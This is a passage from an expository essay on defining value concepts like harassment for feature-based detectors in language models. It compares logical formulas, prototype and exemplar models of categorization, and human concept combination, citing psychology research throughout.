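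Finding a list that fits the examples is also easy. Rivest's method looks for a condition whose matching examples all have the same label, adds both to the list, removes those examples, and repeats. An early choice never prevents the method from finding a list that fits. But all of this assumes that the concept is a decision list of the chosen kind and that the labels are correct. Rivest left learning from noisy labels as an open problem in 1987, and labels for harassment are bound to be noisy because people disagree about what counts as harassment.

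Someone who writes a formula by hand needs far fewer examples because their knowledge of harassment already rules out most formulas, but that knowledge also limits how good the formula can be.

### Cases that the features cannot tell apart

A formula's result depends only on the values of its features, so more examples don't help when two cases have the same feature values but deserve different verdicts. For example, the threats the boxers trade before a fight have the same feature values as the threat to the neighbour, so every formula over these features must give both the same verdict.

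Spanioli and David call this a collision and use it to calculate the highest accuracy that any rule could reach. The best one can do is to give each combination of features its more common label:

best accuracy = (1/N) Σ max(n₀, n₁)

Here N is the number of examples, the sum runs over all combinations of feature values, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of negative and positive examples with each combination. If 100 messages share the boxers' feature values and 90 of them are harassment, no rule over these features can classify more than 90 of them correctly. The same limit applies to a threshold rule or a neural network that takes these features as input, so it is not a weakness of logical formulas in particular.

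Adding another feature, such as "part of an agreed contest", can remove collisions, but each new feature doubles the number of possible combinations. In one of Spanioli and David's experiments, with enough features to remove nearly all collisions, most test cases had combinations that had never appeared in training.

Thresholds cause collisions too. A mild threat and a death threat may differ a lot in activation strength, but a single cut-off turns both into "yes". Two cut-offs, one for any threat and one for a serious threat, would keep them apart. Other collisions can't be fixed from inside the model. "See you tonight" could come from a friend or a stalker, and if the model receives only those words, its activations are the same in both cases.

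### Who does what to whom

The formulas in this section use propositional logic, in which each feature is a single statement that is true or false. Features such as "harm", "A is mentioned" and "B is mentioned" are all true of both "A harms B" and "B harms A". A formula over these features therefore can't distinguish the two sentences, although the difference is essential for most moral purposes.

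Relational logic, also called first-order logic, has statements with ordered places, such as Harms(x, y). It can then express a general rule about anyone who fills those places:

there are people x and y such that Threatens(x, y) AND NOT AgreedToContest(x, y)

Propositional logic can imitate this for a fixed group with a separate feature for each ordered pair of people. Ten people would require 90 features for "threatens" alone, and a conversation about different people would require new ones.

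The harassment formula already has this problem. Someone who tells a friend "my neighbour said he'd break my arm" mentions a threat directed at a person and isn't quoting it for teaching, so the formula could flag the victim. A long window makes the problem worse. If one message discusses a threat in a film and a later one is addressed to a colleague, "threat" and "directed at a person" are both true of the conversation, even though nobody threatened the colleague.

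A better part would be a feature for "the writer threatens the reader", which includes the relation. It is less clear whether models have such features in a readable form. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four older models, the largest with eight billion parameters. It compared each sentence, such as "the lawyer saved the author", with a passive version that kept the meaning ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and a version that swapped the roles ("the author saved the lawyer").

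People's similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom, while the overall similarity of the models' activations reflected grammatical form. The researchers found little evidence of these roles in any subset of the activations they examined. But some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, reliably tracked the roles. These models could therefore extract the roles, but a probe or SAE that reads only the activations might miss them. The results may not hold for current models, which are much larger and have had further training.

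Spanioli and David's small circuits, which have at most five gates, also did worse when relations mattered. On 13 tasks that depend mostly on which concepts appear in a text, such as spam detection, the circuits beat a weighted sum over a full set of SAE features by an average of 2.57 percentage points. On 11 tasks that depend on how sentences or concepts relate to each other, they trailed it by 5.58 points. One of their largest deficits, 8.5 points, was in judging whether an excuse was morally valid. But the weighted sum had no relational logic either. It could use 16,384 features, while the circuits used about four, so the circuits may have trailed more because they lacked relevant features than because they lacked relational logic.

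## Prototypes and remembered cases in human categories

A formula for harassment can be short if all cases share a few conditions. Since the 1970s, psychologists have collected evidence that many everyday categories lack such shared conditions. They mostly studied categories such as furniture and fruit, so their findings apply to honesty or harm only by analogy.

### Categories with no common feature

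In 1953 the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that the things a word refers to need not have anything in common. His best-known example was games. Chess and tennis have winners, but a child who throws a ball against a wall is also playing a game, and nobody wins it. He suggested that games resemble each other the way members of a family do.

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, represented this pattern as four items, AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a letter with at least one other, but no letter occurs in all four. To find out whether real categories look like this, they chose 20 items each from furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. They gave each of 400 psychology students six items, one from each category, and a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. When an attribute listed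 for one item was plainly true of another in the same category, the judges credited it to both.

Four of the categories had exactly one attribute that was true of all 20 items, and the other two had none. Three of those four attributes, such as "you eat it" for fruit, could not define their category because they were also true of many things outside it.

Rosch and Mervis then gave each item a score:

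family resemblance = Σ n(a)

The sum runs over the item's attributes, and n(a) is the number of items in the category that have attribute a. An item scores highly if its attributes are common in the category. Other students had already rated each item's typicality, or how well it fitted their idea of the category. Chair was the most typical piece of furniture and telephone the least. The rankings by score and by typicality agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons.

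When Rosch and Mervis described these results, people tended to insist that the members of a category must have many attributes in common, even if they couldn't name any. They may have been thinking of typical members, which do share many attributes. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero. Anyone who writes a harassment formula with only the obvious cases in mind is likely to make the same mistake, using AND to require conditions that the less obvious cases don't meet.

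The experiment doesn't prove that these categories lack definitions. A student with 90 seconds may not think of the defining attribute, and Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent one. When they showed students pictures of items from narrower categories, such as cars and chairs, they found many more shared attributes. Value concepts may vary in the same way. "Harm" covers about as mixed a collection as "furniture", but cases of "blackmail" might have more in common, as chairs do.

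### Borderline cases and changed minds

If a category had a definition that everyone knew, people should agree about its members and give the same answers when asked again. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested this by having 30 students judge 540 pairs, such as "apple–fruit", in two separate sessions. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers aren't. For moderately typical items, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers.

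*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17% of answers went against the majority and 12% changed after a month. A later replication found 19% and 10%. So a detector that perfectly reproduced a typical student's first answers would match only about 88% of that student's second answers. It would do worse on borderline items, because people changed their minds about some of them as much as 25% of the time, as Hampton notes in *Concepts as Prototypes*.

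The effect on a threshold rule depends on what changed. People may keep the same idea of a sport but become stricter about how much physical effort it takes, which moves the cut-off. Or they may first think of sport as competition and later as exertion, which changes the weights. Chess would then stop counting as a sport, and hiking would start to.

Verheyen and colleagues gave 60 students the same 132 questions about a month apart. They used a statistical model that groups people by which items they favour and separately estimates how strict each person is. Between sessions, 73% of the students changed groups in at least one of six categories, so they had apparently switched criteria, not just become stricter or more lenient. The rate is probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers chose categories in which earlier participants had fallen into two groups, and most of the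 items were borderline. Still, if people do the same with harassment, a developer who asks one reviewer for labels a month apart may be collecting examples of two slightly different concepts.

### Graded answers do not rule out a definition

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) showed in *What some concepts might not be* that typicality ratings don't imply that a category has no definition, although many psychologists had treated them as evidence of this. They repeated the standard experiments with fruit, vegetables, sports and vehicles, and added categories that do seem to have definitions, including odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures.

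People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and they were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category. Researchers had taken both kinds of result as signs of family resemblance. In a third experiment, new participants first said whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. They said it was not for odd numbers, but still gave them graded ratings.

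One explanation that Armstrong and colleagues discuss is that people have both a definition of a category and a quicker procedure for recognising its likely members. For example, Hampton (1998) points out in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* that a typical grandmother has white hair and bakes cookies, but whether someone is a grandmother depends only on whether she is the mother of a parent. Similarly, if a "harassment" feature in a language model is more active on some cases than on others, this doesn't show that harassment lacks a definition.

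The result weakens the argument from typicality, but not the evidence from attribute lists or changed answers. People may rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, but presumably few would change their answer if asked again a month later whether seven is odd.

People have also given some value concepts explicit definitions. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods. The judge listed three conditions: the accused had the property, someone had previously stolen it, and the accused knew it was stolen. If the jury was sure of all three, it had to find the accused guilty. This definition has the form of a composed concept. Legal systems use such definitions to make decisions more predictable, regardless of how the everyday concept is structured. The developers of a harassment detector could define harassment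 this way for the same reason.

People who stipulate a definition still can't foresee every case. Hampton mentions electric scooters, which forced lawmakers to update traffic rules. An official definition also doesn't have to be a list of necessary conditions. The 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual allowed a diagnosis when a patient had a certain number of symptoms from a longer list, so two patients with the same disorder could have quite different symptoms.

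### The prototype model as a formula

On the prototype view, people compare a case with a summary of the category. Hampton's version from 1998 needs a set of attributes, a way to measure similarity and a cut-off. In the simplest form, the rule says yes when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ c

This is a threshold rule, with a weight w for each attribute and a cut-off c. Suppose someone's rule for harassment has a cut-off of 5 and gives a threat a weight of 3, an insult 2, repetition 2, and ignoring a request to stop 3. Repeated insults after a request to stop score 7 and count as harassment, while a single threat scores 3 and doesn't. No single attribute is necessary or sufficient under this rule.

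The model explains several of the findings. Cases far above the cut-off are typical members, and cases near it are borderline, so a small change in the weights or in c can reverse the answer for a borderline case. The model also explains why, as Hampton reports, people generally can't state a rule when asked, since few people could list a dozen attributes with their weights.

The prototype view is therefore more compatible with logic than it first appears. Hampton points out that the rule always corresponds to some Boolean expression, though usually a complex one. If every weight is 1, a cut-off of n gives an AND of all n attributes and a cut-off of 1 gives an OR. The very long formulas come from cut-offs in between, for the same reason that counting signs of manipulation took so many conjunctions.

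Hampton allows a prototype to include any attribute that people associate with the category, including function and origin, although critics often assume that similarity means looking alike. A prototype for lying could include the speaker's intention, if one of the model's features represents it.

### The difference of two averages is a prototype classifier

*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) defines a prototype as the average of a category's members. Its simplest model compares a new item with the average of each category. Developers who work with language models already use prototypes, usually without calling them that, when they build a steering vector or a probe by subtracting one average activation from another.

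With two categories, the two methods are the same. Let μ₊ be the average activation for the examples and μ₋ the average for the non-examples. A text with activation h is closer to the examples' average when

‖h − μ₊‖² < ‖h − μ₋‖²

Expanding both sides, cancelling ‖h‖² and rearranging gives

(μ₊ − μ₋)·h > ½(‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²)

The left side is the score along the difference-of-means direction v = μ₊ − μ₋. The right side is a fixed number, so it acts as the threshold τ. Choosing another τ favours one of the prototypes but doesn't change the direction.

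The psychological model can also give a probability. Battleday and colleagues convert distances into similarities and compare the similarities across categories. For two categories, their simplest model becomes

P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2γ v·(h − m)))

where m is the point halfway between the averages and γ controls how sharply the answer changes near the boundary. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gives an S-shaped curve of the same kind. It chooses its weights to fit the labels, though, instead of taking them from the averages.

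None of this shows that a language model stores concepts as prototypes. Averaging activations produces a prototype however the network represents the concept. But the psychological research suggests two ways a direction computed by averaging can go wrong.

The direction depends on the non-examples as much as on the examples. If the non-examples for harassment are recipes and weather reports, v will mostly detect hostile language and will be poor at distinguishing harassment from an angry but legitimate complaint. People's sense of typicality also seems to depend on contrasts with other categories. In another of Rosch and Mervis's experiments, the more typical an item was of its category, the less strongly people associated it with other categories.

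An average can also be the wrong summary of a category. For many categories, people consider an ideal member the most typical, according to Rein, Goldwater and Markman in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?*. Honesty may well be one of these categories. The average of a thousand fairly honest answers includes their hedging and convenient omissions, so steering a model towards it may produce answers that are only fairly honest. A developer who wants more honest answers would have to choose examples that are closer to the ideal.

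### Comparing with every remembered case

On the exemplar view, people don't need a summary. They compare a new case with the individual cases they remember and choose the category whose members are more similar in total. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer introduced the classic version, the context model, in 1978. In its simplest form, the similarity between a new case i and a remembered case j is a product over their features:

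η(i, j) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The model calculates the similarity of two cases by multiplying together a number for each feature, which is 1 if the cases match on that feature and smaller if they don't. If every mismatch contributes 0.2, two cases with one mismatch have a similarity of 0.2, while two cases with three mismatches have a similarity of 0.008. A very close match to one case can therefore count for more than a loose resemblance to many.

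Robert Nosofsky extended this to features that vary by degree, in what he called the generalised context model. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, use the following form:

d(i, j) = c Σ wₖ |xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ|

η(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j))

P(A | i) = Σ η(i, A's cases) / [Σ η(i, A's cases) + Σ η(i, B's cases)]

The weights wₖ, which sum to 1, set how much attention each feature gets. The sensitivity c (not the cut-off of the prototype rule) sets how quickly similarity falls as cases become more different. For yes-or-no features, this is the context model, with a mismatch on feature k multiplying similarity by exp(−cwₖ).

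### A case on which the models disagree

Suppose a moderator has already judged eight invented cases:

| Case | Threat | Insult | Repeated | By name | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ex-partner's daily threats and insults | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | harassment |
| Nightly threats to a witness | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | harassment |
| Daily insults to a classmate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | harassment |
| Weekly threats and insults to "the tenant" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | harassment |
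| A boxer's speech about his opponent before a fight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | not harassment |
| A polite question to a shop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not harassment |
| One rude reply to a stranger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | not harassment |
| A weekly newsletter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | not harassment |

A wrestler now gives a similar speech about a rival, so the new case has the values (1, 1, 0, 1).

The prototype model needs the two averages. They are (0.75, 0.75, 1, 0.75) for harassment and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for the rest. The squared distances from the new case are

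- harassment: 0.0625 + 0.0625 + 1 + 0.0625 = 1.19
- not harassment: 0.5625 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 1.44

The wrestler is closer to the harassment prototype, so the model says harassment.

For the exemplar model, let each mismatch contribute 0.2. Going down the table, the similarities add up to

- harassment: 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.32
- not harassment: 1 + 0.008 + 0.04 + 0.0016 = 1.05

The probability of harassment is 0.32/(0.32 + 1.05), or about 23%, so this model classifies the case as not harassment. Nearly all of the 1.05 for "not harassment" comes from the boxer.

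The result depends on the sensitivity. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.8 instead of 0.2, the sums become 2.72 and 2.56, and the exemplar model also classifies the case as harassment. At low sensitivity, every mismatch reduces similarity by about the same amount, so the sum depends on the average number of mismatches, which can be calculated from the category averages. At very high sensitivity, only exact matches count, so the model becomes a lookup table, much like the formula with a separate conjunction for every combination.

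In this example, counting "repeated" double in the distances makes the prototype model classify the wrestler correctly and keeps the other seven kinds of case right. No weights help with Anna and Ben, who are treated unfairly when exactly one of them gets paid. The fair and unfair cases have the same average, half a payment each, so the difference of means is zero. If each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, "only Anna paid" has a total similarity of 1.04 to the unfair cases and 0.4 to the fair ones, so the exemplar model gives it a 1.04/(1.04 + 0.4) = 72% chance of being unfair.

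Remembering cases does not prevent collisions, however. The exemplar model would also excuse a neighbour's threat and insult if they had the same four feature values as the wrestler's speech.

### Which model fits people better

Exemplar models did better in most of the early laboratory comparisons. Smith and Minda thought the experiments had favoured these models. A typical study had about four items per category, which participants saw again and again, and researchers analysed their answers only at the end of training. Under those conditions people may simply memorise the items.

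Smith and Minda followed each student's progress with two categories of seven six-letter nonsense words. The categories had prototypes, such as "gafuzi" for one and "wysero" for the other. In half the groups, each category included an outlier that shared five of its six letters with the opposite prototype. The "gafuzi" category, for example, could contain both "gafuri" and "wysezo", which have no letter in common at any position. No weighted sum of letters can sort such categories correctly.

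The researchers fitted both models to each student's answers in blocks of 56 trials. They measured each model's error as the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed proportions. In the first experiment, with 32 students, the prototype model fitted the early answers better. Its error was 0.49 for categories with outliers and 0.46 for those without, while the other model's error was 0.54 for both. By the end, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

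A second experiment gave 32 other students 560 trials instead of 392. For categories with outliers, the prototype model again fit better early on (0.47 against 0.56), but the exemplar model fit much better at the end (0.30 against 0.65). The exemplar model also fit better at the end for categories without outliers. Smith and Minda concluded that people tend to start with prototypes and come to rely on individual items as they get to know them.

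To check the size of the early advantage, the researchers simulated 500 learners who used only prototypes. The prototype model's advantage for these learners was 0.07, about the same as the average of 0.065 for real students in the first experiment. The students' early answers were therefore consistent with using only prototypes, though this doesn't rule out other strategies.

*Are there representational shifts during category learning?* offers a different account of the early stage. It found that people first generalised from single features, as if using simple rules, and only later from similarity to remembered items. Smith and Minda had considered this possibility. In their data, the best rule based on one letter had an average error of 1.70 or 1.37, depending on the type of category, compared with about 0.5 or less for the prototype model. But their prototype model allowed for guessing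 and their rule model did not, which gave the prototype model a considerable advantage when people were just starting to learn. The later shift towards remembered cases is better supported, because both studies found it.

Nearly all of these tests used artificial categories with simple stimuli, as Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar point out in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*. A six-letter nonsense word is much simpler than a conversation that may or may not be harassment.

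### A test on the features of neural networks

Battleday and colleagues made the comparison with photographs, using features that neural networks had learned. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people about 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, including birds, cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph received about 50 judgements, so the models had to predict how people's answers divided, not just the most common answer. People agreed about most of the photographs, and most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks.

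The researchers ran each photograph through several computer-vision methods and used the resulting lists of numbers as features. Their prototype models compared a photograph with the average for each category, and some versions also learned how much weight to give each feature. Their exemplar models compared the photograph with every stored member of each category and added up the similarities.

The choice of features had a large effect on how well the models predicted people's answers. With the best features, prototype and exemplar models performed about equally well. The 2019 preprint, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks*, reported that prototypes outperformed exemplars, but the published paper claims only that prototypes can perform comparably to exemplars.

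This is encouraging for anyone who uses a difference of means. Exemplar models can represent category boundaries of almost any shape, but here that flexibility helped little. A likely reason is that a network that learns to classify photographs well has to arrange its features so that a simple final step can separate the categories. A cat in an odd position may then end up close to other cats.

The finding may not apply to value concepts. People disagreed about these photographs partly because the images were so small that a distant bird could look like a plane. Larger images would settle many of those disagreements, but two people who have read every message in a conversation can still disagree about whether it was harassment. The networks had also learned to separate cats from trucks using very large collections of images, whereas a language model may have no features that separate a boxer's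 threats from a neighbour's as clearly.

Researchers could run the same comparison on a language model. They would need many people's verdicts on thousands of conversations and the model's activations for each conversation. If averages predicted the verdicts as well as stored cases did, a threshold rule over a few good features would look much more promising. If stored cases predicted them clearly better, the concept would probably contain clusters or exceptions that are lost in averaging.

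### Weights or a library of cases

The two views suggest different ways to specify a value. Someone who follows the prototype view chooses features, gives each a weight and sets a cut-off. A reviewer can read the result and object, for example, that threats should count for more. But changing that weight changes the verdict on many cases, including some that nobody has checked. Whoever sets the weights also has to put numbers on judgements that people normally make without numbers.

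Someone who follows the exemplar view builds a detector by collecting cases and their verdicts. This suits people who can recognise harassment but can't define it. If the detector wrongly flags a boxer, a moderator can add that case to the library with the correct verdict. At high sensitivity, the addition changes the verdicts only for very similar cases. The detector can also show which stored cases most influenced a verdict.

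A library of cases still needs a measure of similarity, and part of the value judgement is hidden in that measure. The moderator who adds the boxer's case has not said whether the threats were acceptable because they came only once, because both men had agreed to fight, or because the audience knew it was a show. The weights in the similarity measure determine by default how much each reason counts, whereas someone writing a rule with AND has to state the relevant conditions explicitly.

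It makes sense to keep the individual cases even if the finished detector uses weights, because they can't be recovered from an average. Hintzman (1986), in *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model*, simulated a memory that stored only separate experiences and could still produce a prototype when given the category's name. A developer could also use a short rule for most cases and store only the exceptions, which psychologists have tested in human learners.

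A library of cases can also preserve disagreement. If seven out of ten moderators call a stored case harassment, the exemplar model can add 0.7 of its similarity to a new case to the total for harassment and 0.3 to the total for not harassment. New cases like it will then receive an intermediate probability, and the developer can send them to a person instead of forcing a yes or a no.

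## How people combine concepts with and, or and not

A composed concept can apply a threshold to each of its parts and join the results with ordinary logic. A message that narrowly fails one condition of an AND then fails the whole formula, however strongly it meets the others. People are often more forgiving when they combine everyday concepts.

### Sports which are games

*Compositionality and Concepts* (Hampton, 2017) describes a 1988 study in which Hampton asked 36 people whether each of 43 recreational activities was a sport and whether it was a game. Four weeks later, they judged which activities were "sports which are games" or "games which are sports". If these phrases worked like AND, people would accept only the activities they had put in both categories, such as tennis.

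When asked which activities were sports which are games, people accepted 25% of those they had called games but not sports, and 54% of those they had called sports but not games. They made the opposite error, rejecting an activity they had put in both categories, in 11% of cases. Psychologists call the more common error overextension, because the combined category extends to things that fail one of its conditions. For example, *Conjunctions of Visually Based Categories* (Hampton, 1996) reports that most people who called chess a game but not a sport later accepted it as a sport which is a game.

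In the final session, the expected answer was yes for only about a quarter of the activities, so people may have said yes too often to balance their yes and no answers. Hampton added new items to raise that share to half, but the rate of overextension for the original items didn't change.

He found the same effect with six other pairs of categories, such as pets and birds. The order of the words mattered, although "A AND B" is logically the same as "B AND A". For instance, "weapons which are tools" and "tools which are weapons" had different members. Hampton then predicted the average rating for each combination from the average ratings A and B for its parts, with an equation of the form

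combination = b₀ + b₁A + b₂B + b₃AB

The last term lets the effect of one rating depend on the other. On average, this explained 93% of the variation in the ratings, so people were breaking the rules of logic in a very regular way.

### Could people just have changed their minds?

People often change their answers about borderline items within a month. Someone who decides in the meantime that chess is a sport could accept it as "a sport which is a game" without breaking any rule. But changes of mind should cause errors equally in both directions. If an item has the same probability p of passing both parts in each session, then

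P(passes only in the first) = p − P(passes in both sessions) = P(passes only in the second)

Chater, Lyon and Myers (1990), in *Why Are Conjunctive Categories Overextended?*, derived the same prediction from a more detailed model and tested it on 16 students in Edinburgh. In the second session, one group judged combinations such as "a machine which is also a vehicle". A control group judged the single categories again, and the researchers joined those answers with AND. Overextensions made up 12.0% of answers in the group that judged combinations and 5.4% in the control group. Errors in the other direction made up 3.1% and 4.2%, respectively. The experiment was small, but the difference remained in another group that could also answer "just a machine" or "just a vehicle".

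These researchers suggest that people look for the best overall fit. A director looking for a tall, handsome, blond man with a Scottish accent and a good memory will probably settle for average height if everything else is right. If so, people should become more lenient as the number of requirements grows. They tested this on 36 other students, using sets of three categories such as food, plant and flavouring. There were 34 overextensions when students judged the categories separately, 53 when they combined two and 117 when they combined all three.

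A formula does the opposite, because each condition added with AND makes it stricter. A developer who adds conditions to match people's judgement more closely may therefore end up further away from it.

Students did not overextend every concept. In the groups of three, they overextended "pet" 22 times but never "bird", perhaps because people treat being a bird as all or nothing. But they never overextended "luxury" either, and being a luxury is clearly a matter of degree, so vagueness can't be the whole explanation.

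Another possible explanation is that words like "chess" bring different things to mind on different occasions, such as a tournament or a quiet evening at home. Hampton's 1996 experiments therefore used pictures. He showed 48 students shapes between an A and an H, in colours between blue and green, and cartoon faces that varied in mood and apparent intelligence. The students still overextended combinations such as "green H", and did so more often with the faces than with the letters.

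### Or and not

When people judge whether something is "A or B", they sometimes accept more than logic allows. Nobody in Hampton's research called a mushroom a fruit, and 50% called it a vegetable, but 90% said that it was "a fruit or a vegetable". In other cases people accept less than logic requires, which is more common according to *Quantum Interference and Superposition in Cognition* (2007), a reanalysis of Hampton's data.

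People seldom called a horse a vehicle, but often called it "a vehicle that is not a machine", which is an example of overextension. *Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts* (2014) tested 80 people on pairs such as fruits and vegetables, and found several items that were overextended for both "A and B" and "A and not B", although in logic nothing can belong to both.

This matters for exception clauses. People might not call a stern letter from a debt collector a threat, but they might accept it as "a threat that isn't violent". A formula that checks for "threat" first would reject the letter before checking for violence.

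### Pooling two sets of features

Hampton's explanation is that people merge the two concepts into what he calls a composite prototype. Sports involve exercise and training, and games involve competition and fun, so a sport that is a game should have most of these features. People then compare an activity with this merged list of features instead of checking each category separately.

He illustrates this with two concepts that have three features each. An item belongs to each concept if it has at least two of that concept's features. The merged concept has all six features, and an item needs four of them to belong to it.

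| Item | Features of A | Features of B | In A? | In B? | A AND B | Merged concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes (4 of 6) |
| Item 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | yes | no | no | yes (4 of 6) |

Item 2 is like chess, which is such a good game that it makes up for being a poor sport. Written as formulas, the two rules are

(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 2) AND (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 2)

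a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ ≥ 4

Six features have 64 combinations. The AND rule accepts 16 of these. The merged rule accepts those 16 and six others that have three features of one concept and one of the other. This result depends on the cut-off. If the merged concept required five features, it would accept only seven combinations and leave out nine that belong to both A and B. Hampton acknowledges that pooling alone doesn't explain why people usually include too much.

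A developer could use either rule with the same features. Pooling can also happen unintentionally, for example when someone adds two steering vectors and a strong push towards one concept makes up for a weak push towards the other.

### Features that disappear and features that appear

Hampton asked people to list the features of two categories and of their combination. Other people rated how important each feature was for each category and for the combination. A feature's importance for the combination was usually close to a weighted average of its importance for the two categories.

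Some features disappeared, though. Pets are cuddly and birds fly south in winter, but people didn't think either was true of pet birds. People also said that pet birds live in cages and may talk, which they don't say of pets or birds in general. Hampton and Jönsson, in *Typicality and Compositionality*, trace these new features, known as emergent features, to knowledge from outside the two concepts, such as memories of pet shops. Features tend to disappear when they conflict. For example, it is hard to imagine that something cold and slimy is also cuddly.

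Value concepts probably have emergent features too. Giving a gift is usually kind, and there is nothing wrong with being a planning official. But if a builder gives a planning official a gift, people wonder what the builder expects in return. The formula "gift AND recipient is an official" would find the relevant messages. But a formula for bribery also needs a feature for expecting a favour, which wouldn't appear in a list of what gifts and officials are usually like.

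### The argument from pet fish

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued in 1981 that prototypes can't explain how people combine concepts. For example, a guppy isn't a typical pet or a typical fish, but it is a very typical pet fish.

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used such examples to argue that concepts aren't prototypes. People can understand endlessly many new phrases, so the meaning of a phrase must depend only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together, a principle called compositionality. Prototypes don't follow this principle, because a typical pet fish can't be worked out from a typical pet and a typical fish. Fodor and Lepore added that phrases such as "isn't a cat" have a clear meaning but no prototype.

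Hampton and Jönsson agree that prototypes aren't compositional in this strict sense, but they deny that concepts have to be. They think the content of a combined concept depends on its parts, their arrangement and general knowledge. Understanding endlessly many phrases requires only rules that can be applied repeatedly, and such rules can work with prototypes. For example, to judge whether something "isn't a cat", people could compare it with the cat prototype and say yes if it's different enough.

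The weak point of this reply is its appeal to general knowledge, which could explain almost any result after the fact. Hampton and Jönsson recognise this problem but point out that their approach makes predictions. In one of their studies, for example, the more likely people thought ravens were to have a feature, the more likely they tended to think young jungle ravens were to have it.

Osherson and Smith drew a more modest conclusion than Fodor and Lepore. They proposed that typicality depends on merged concepts but membership follows logic, so something is a pet fish only if it is a pet and a fish. In the sports study, people's yes-or-no answers about membership didn't always follow logic, but the proposal could still be right about how people ought to answer.

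A composed concept is designed to depend only on its features and how they are combined, so any general knowledge has to come from the features themselves or from the person who chooses them.

### Why the minimum rule fails

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with grades between 0 and 1. In the standard version,

A AND B = min(A, B)

A OR B = max(A, B)

This looks convenient for neural networks, because a feature's strength is already a number and wouldn't need a threshold. But people's judgements don't follow these rules. The table uses the mushroom figures and two examples from Hampton's data that *Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018) discusses:

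| Item | Grades for the parts | Combination | Fuzzy logic | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razor | weapon 0.63, tool 0.78 | weapon and tool | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Ashtray | home furnishing 0.70, furniture 0.30 | home furnishing or furniture | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Mushroom | fruit 0, vegetable 0.50 | fruit or vegetable | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Taking an average instead of the minimum wouldn't explain the razor's 0.83, which is higher than both of its separate grades. The mushroom doesn't fit ordinary probability either, because the probability of an OR can't exceed the sum of the probabilities of its parts.

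Osherson and Smith had a more general objection. Suppose a shape halfway between a circle and a square has a grade of 0.5 for each, and 0.6 for "round". The minimum rule gives it 0.5 both as a "round circle" and as a "round square", but it is clearly a much better round square. Any other rule that uses only these grades will also score the two equally, because the inputs are the same. Hampton's equation did well because its weights could be fitted to the concepts, but one set of weights won't work for every combination.

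A formula that combines more basic features, such as four equal sides and rounded corners, could distinguish a round square from a round circle. This is a reason to build value concepts from fairly specific features, even though broad ones are easier to find in a network.

### Whether language models do the same

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habits. Most of the relevant tests are about probability. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a politically radical student and judge that she is more likely to have become a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The error is called the conjunction fallacy.

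*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3, on 50 items of this kind. The models gave the combination a higher probability than one of its parts in 0–10% of cases. This low error rate is encouraging, but it may depend on the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the original problem and an edited version. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times and the edited version wrongly all 500 times, so it may simply have learned the answer to a famous puzzle.

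Evidence about categories is less direct. In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on combined concepts and found that their answers, like people's answers to the same tests, don't fit classical probability. The researchers interpret this as quantum-like structure, but *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that classical models can also produce the conjunction fallacy if answering one question affects the answer to the next.

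Even if models pool features as people do, they may pool different ones. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of properties that people and 21 models associate with words. For abstract words, which include the names of most value concepts, the best models' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.33 with people's, compared with about 0.91 between groups of people.

A researcher could easily give a language model Hampton's questions about sports and games in separate conversations, but examining the model's activations as well would be more useful. If the model has a single feature for "hostile and persistent" that works by pooling, that feature will give different results from a formula that joins "hostile" and "persistent" with AND. The developer would then have to decide which is right.

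### Mistakes to correct or meaning to match

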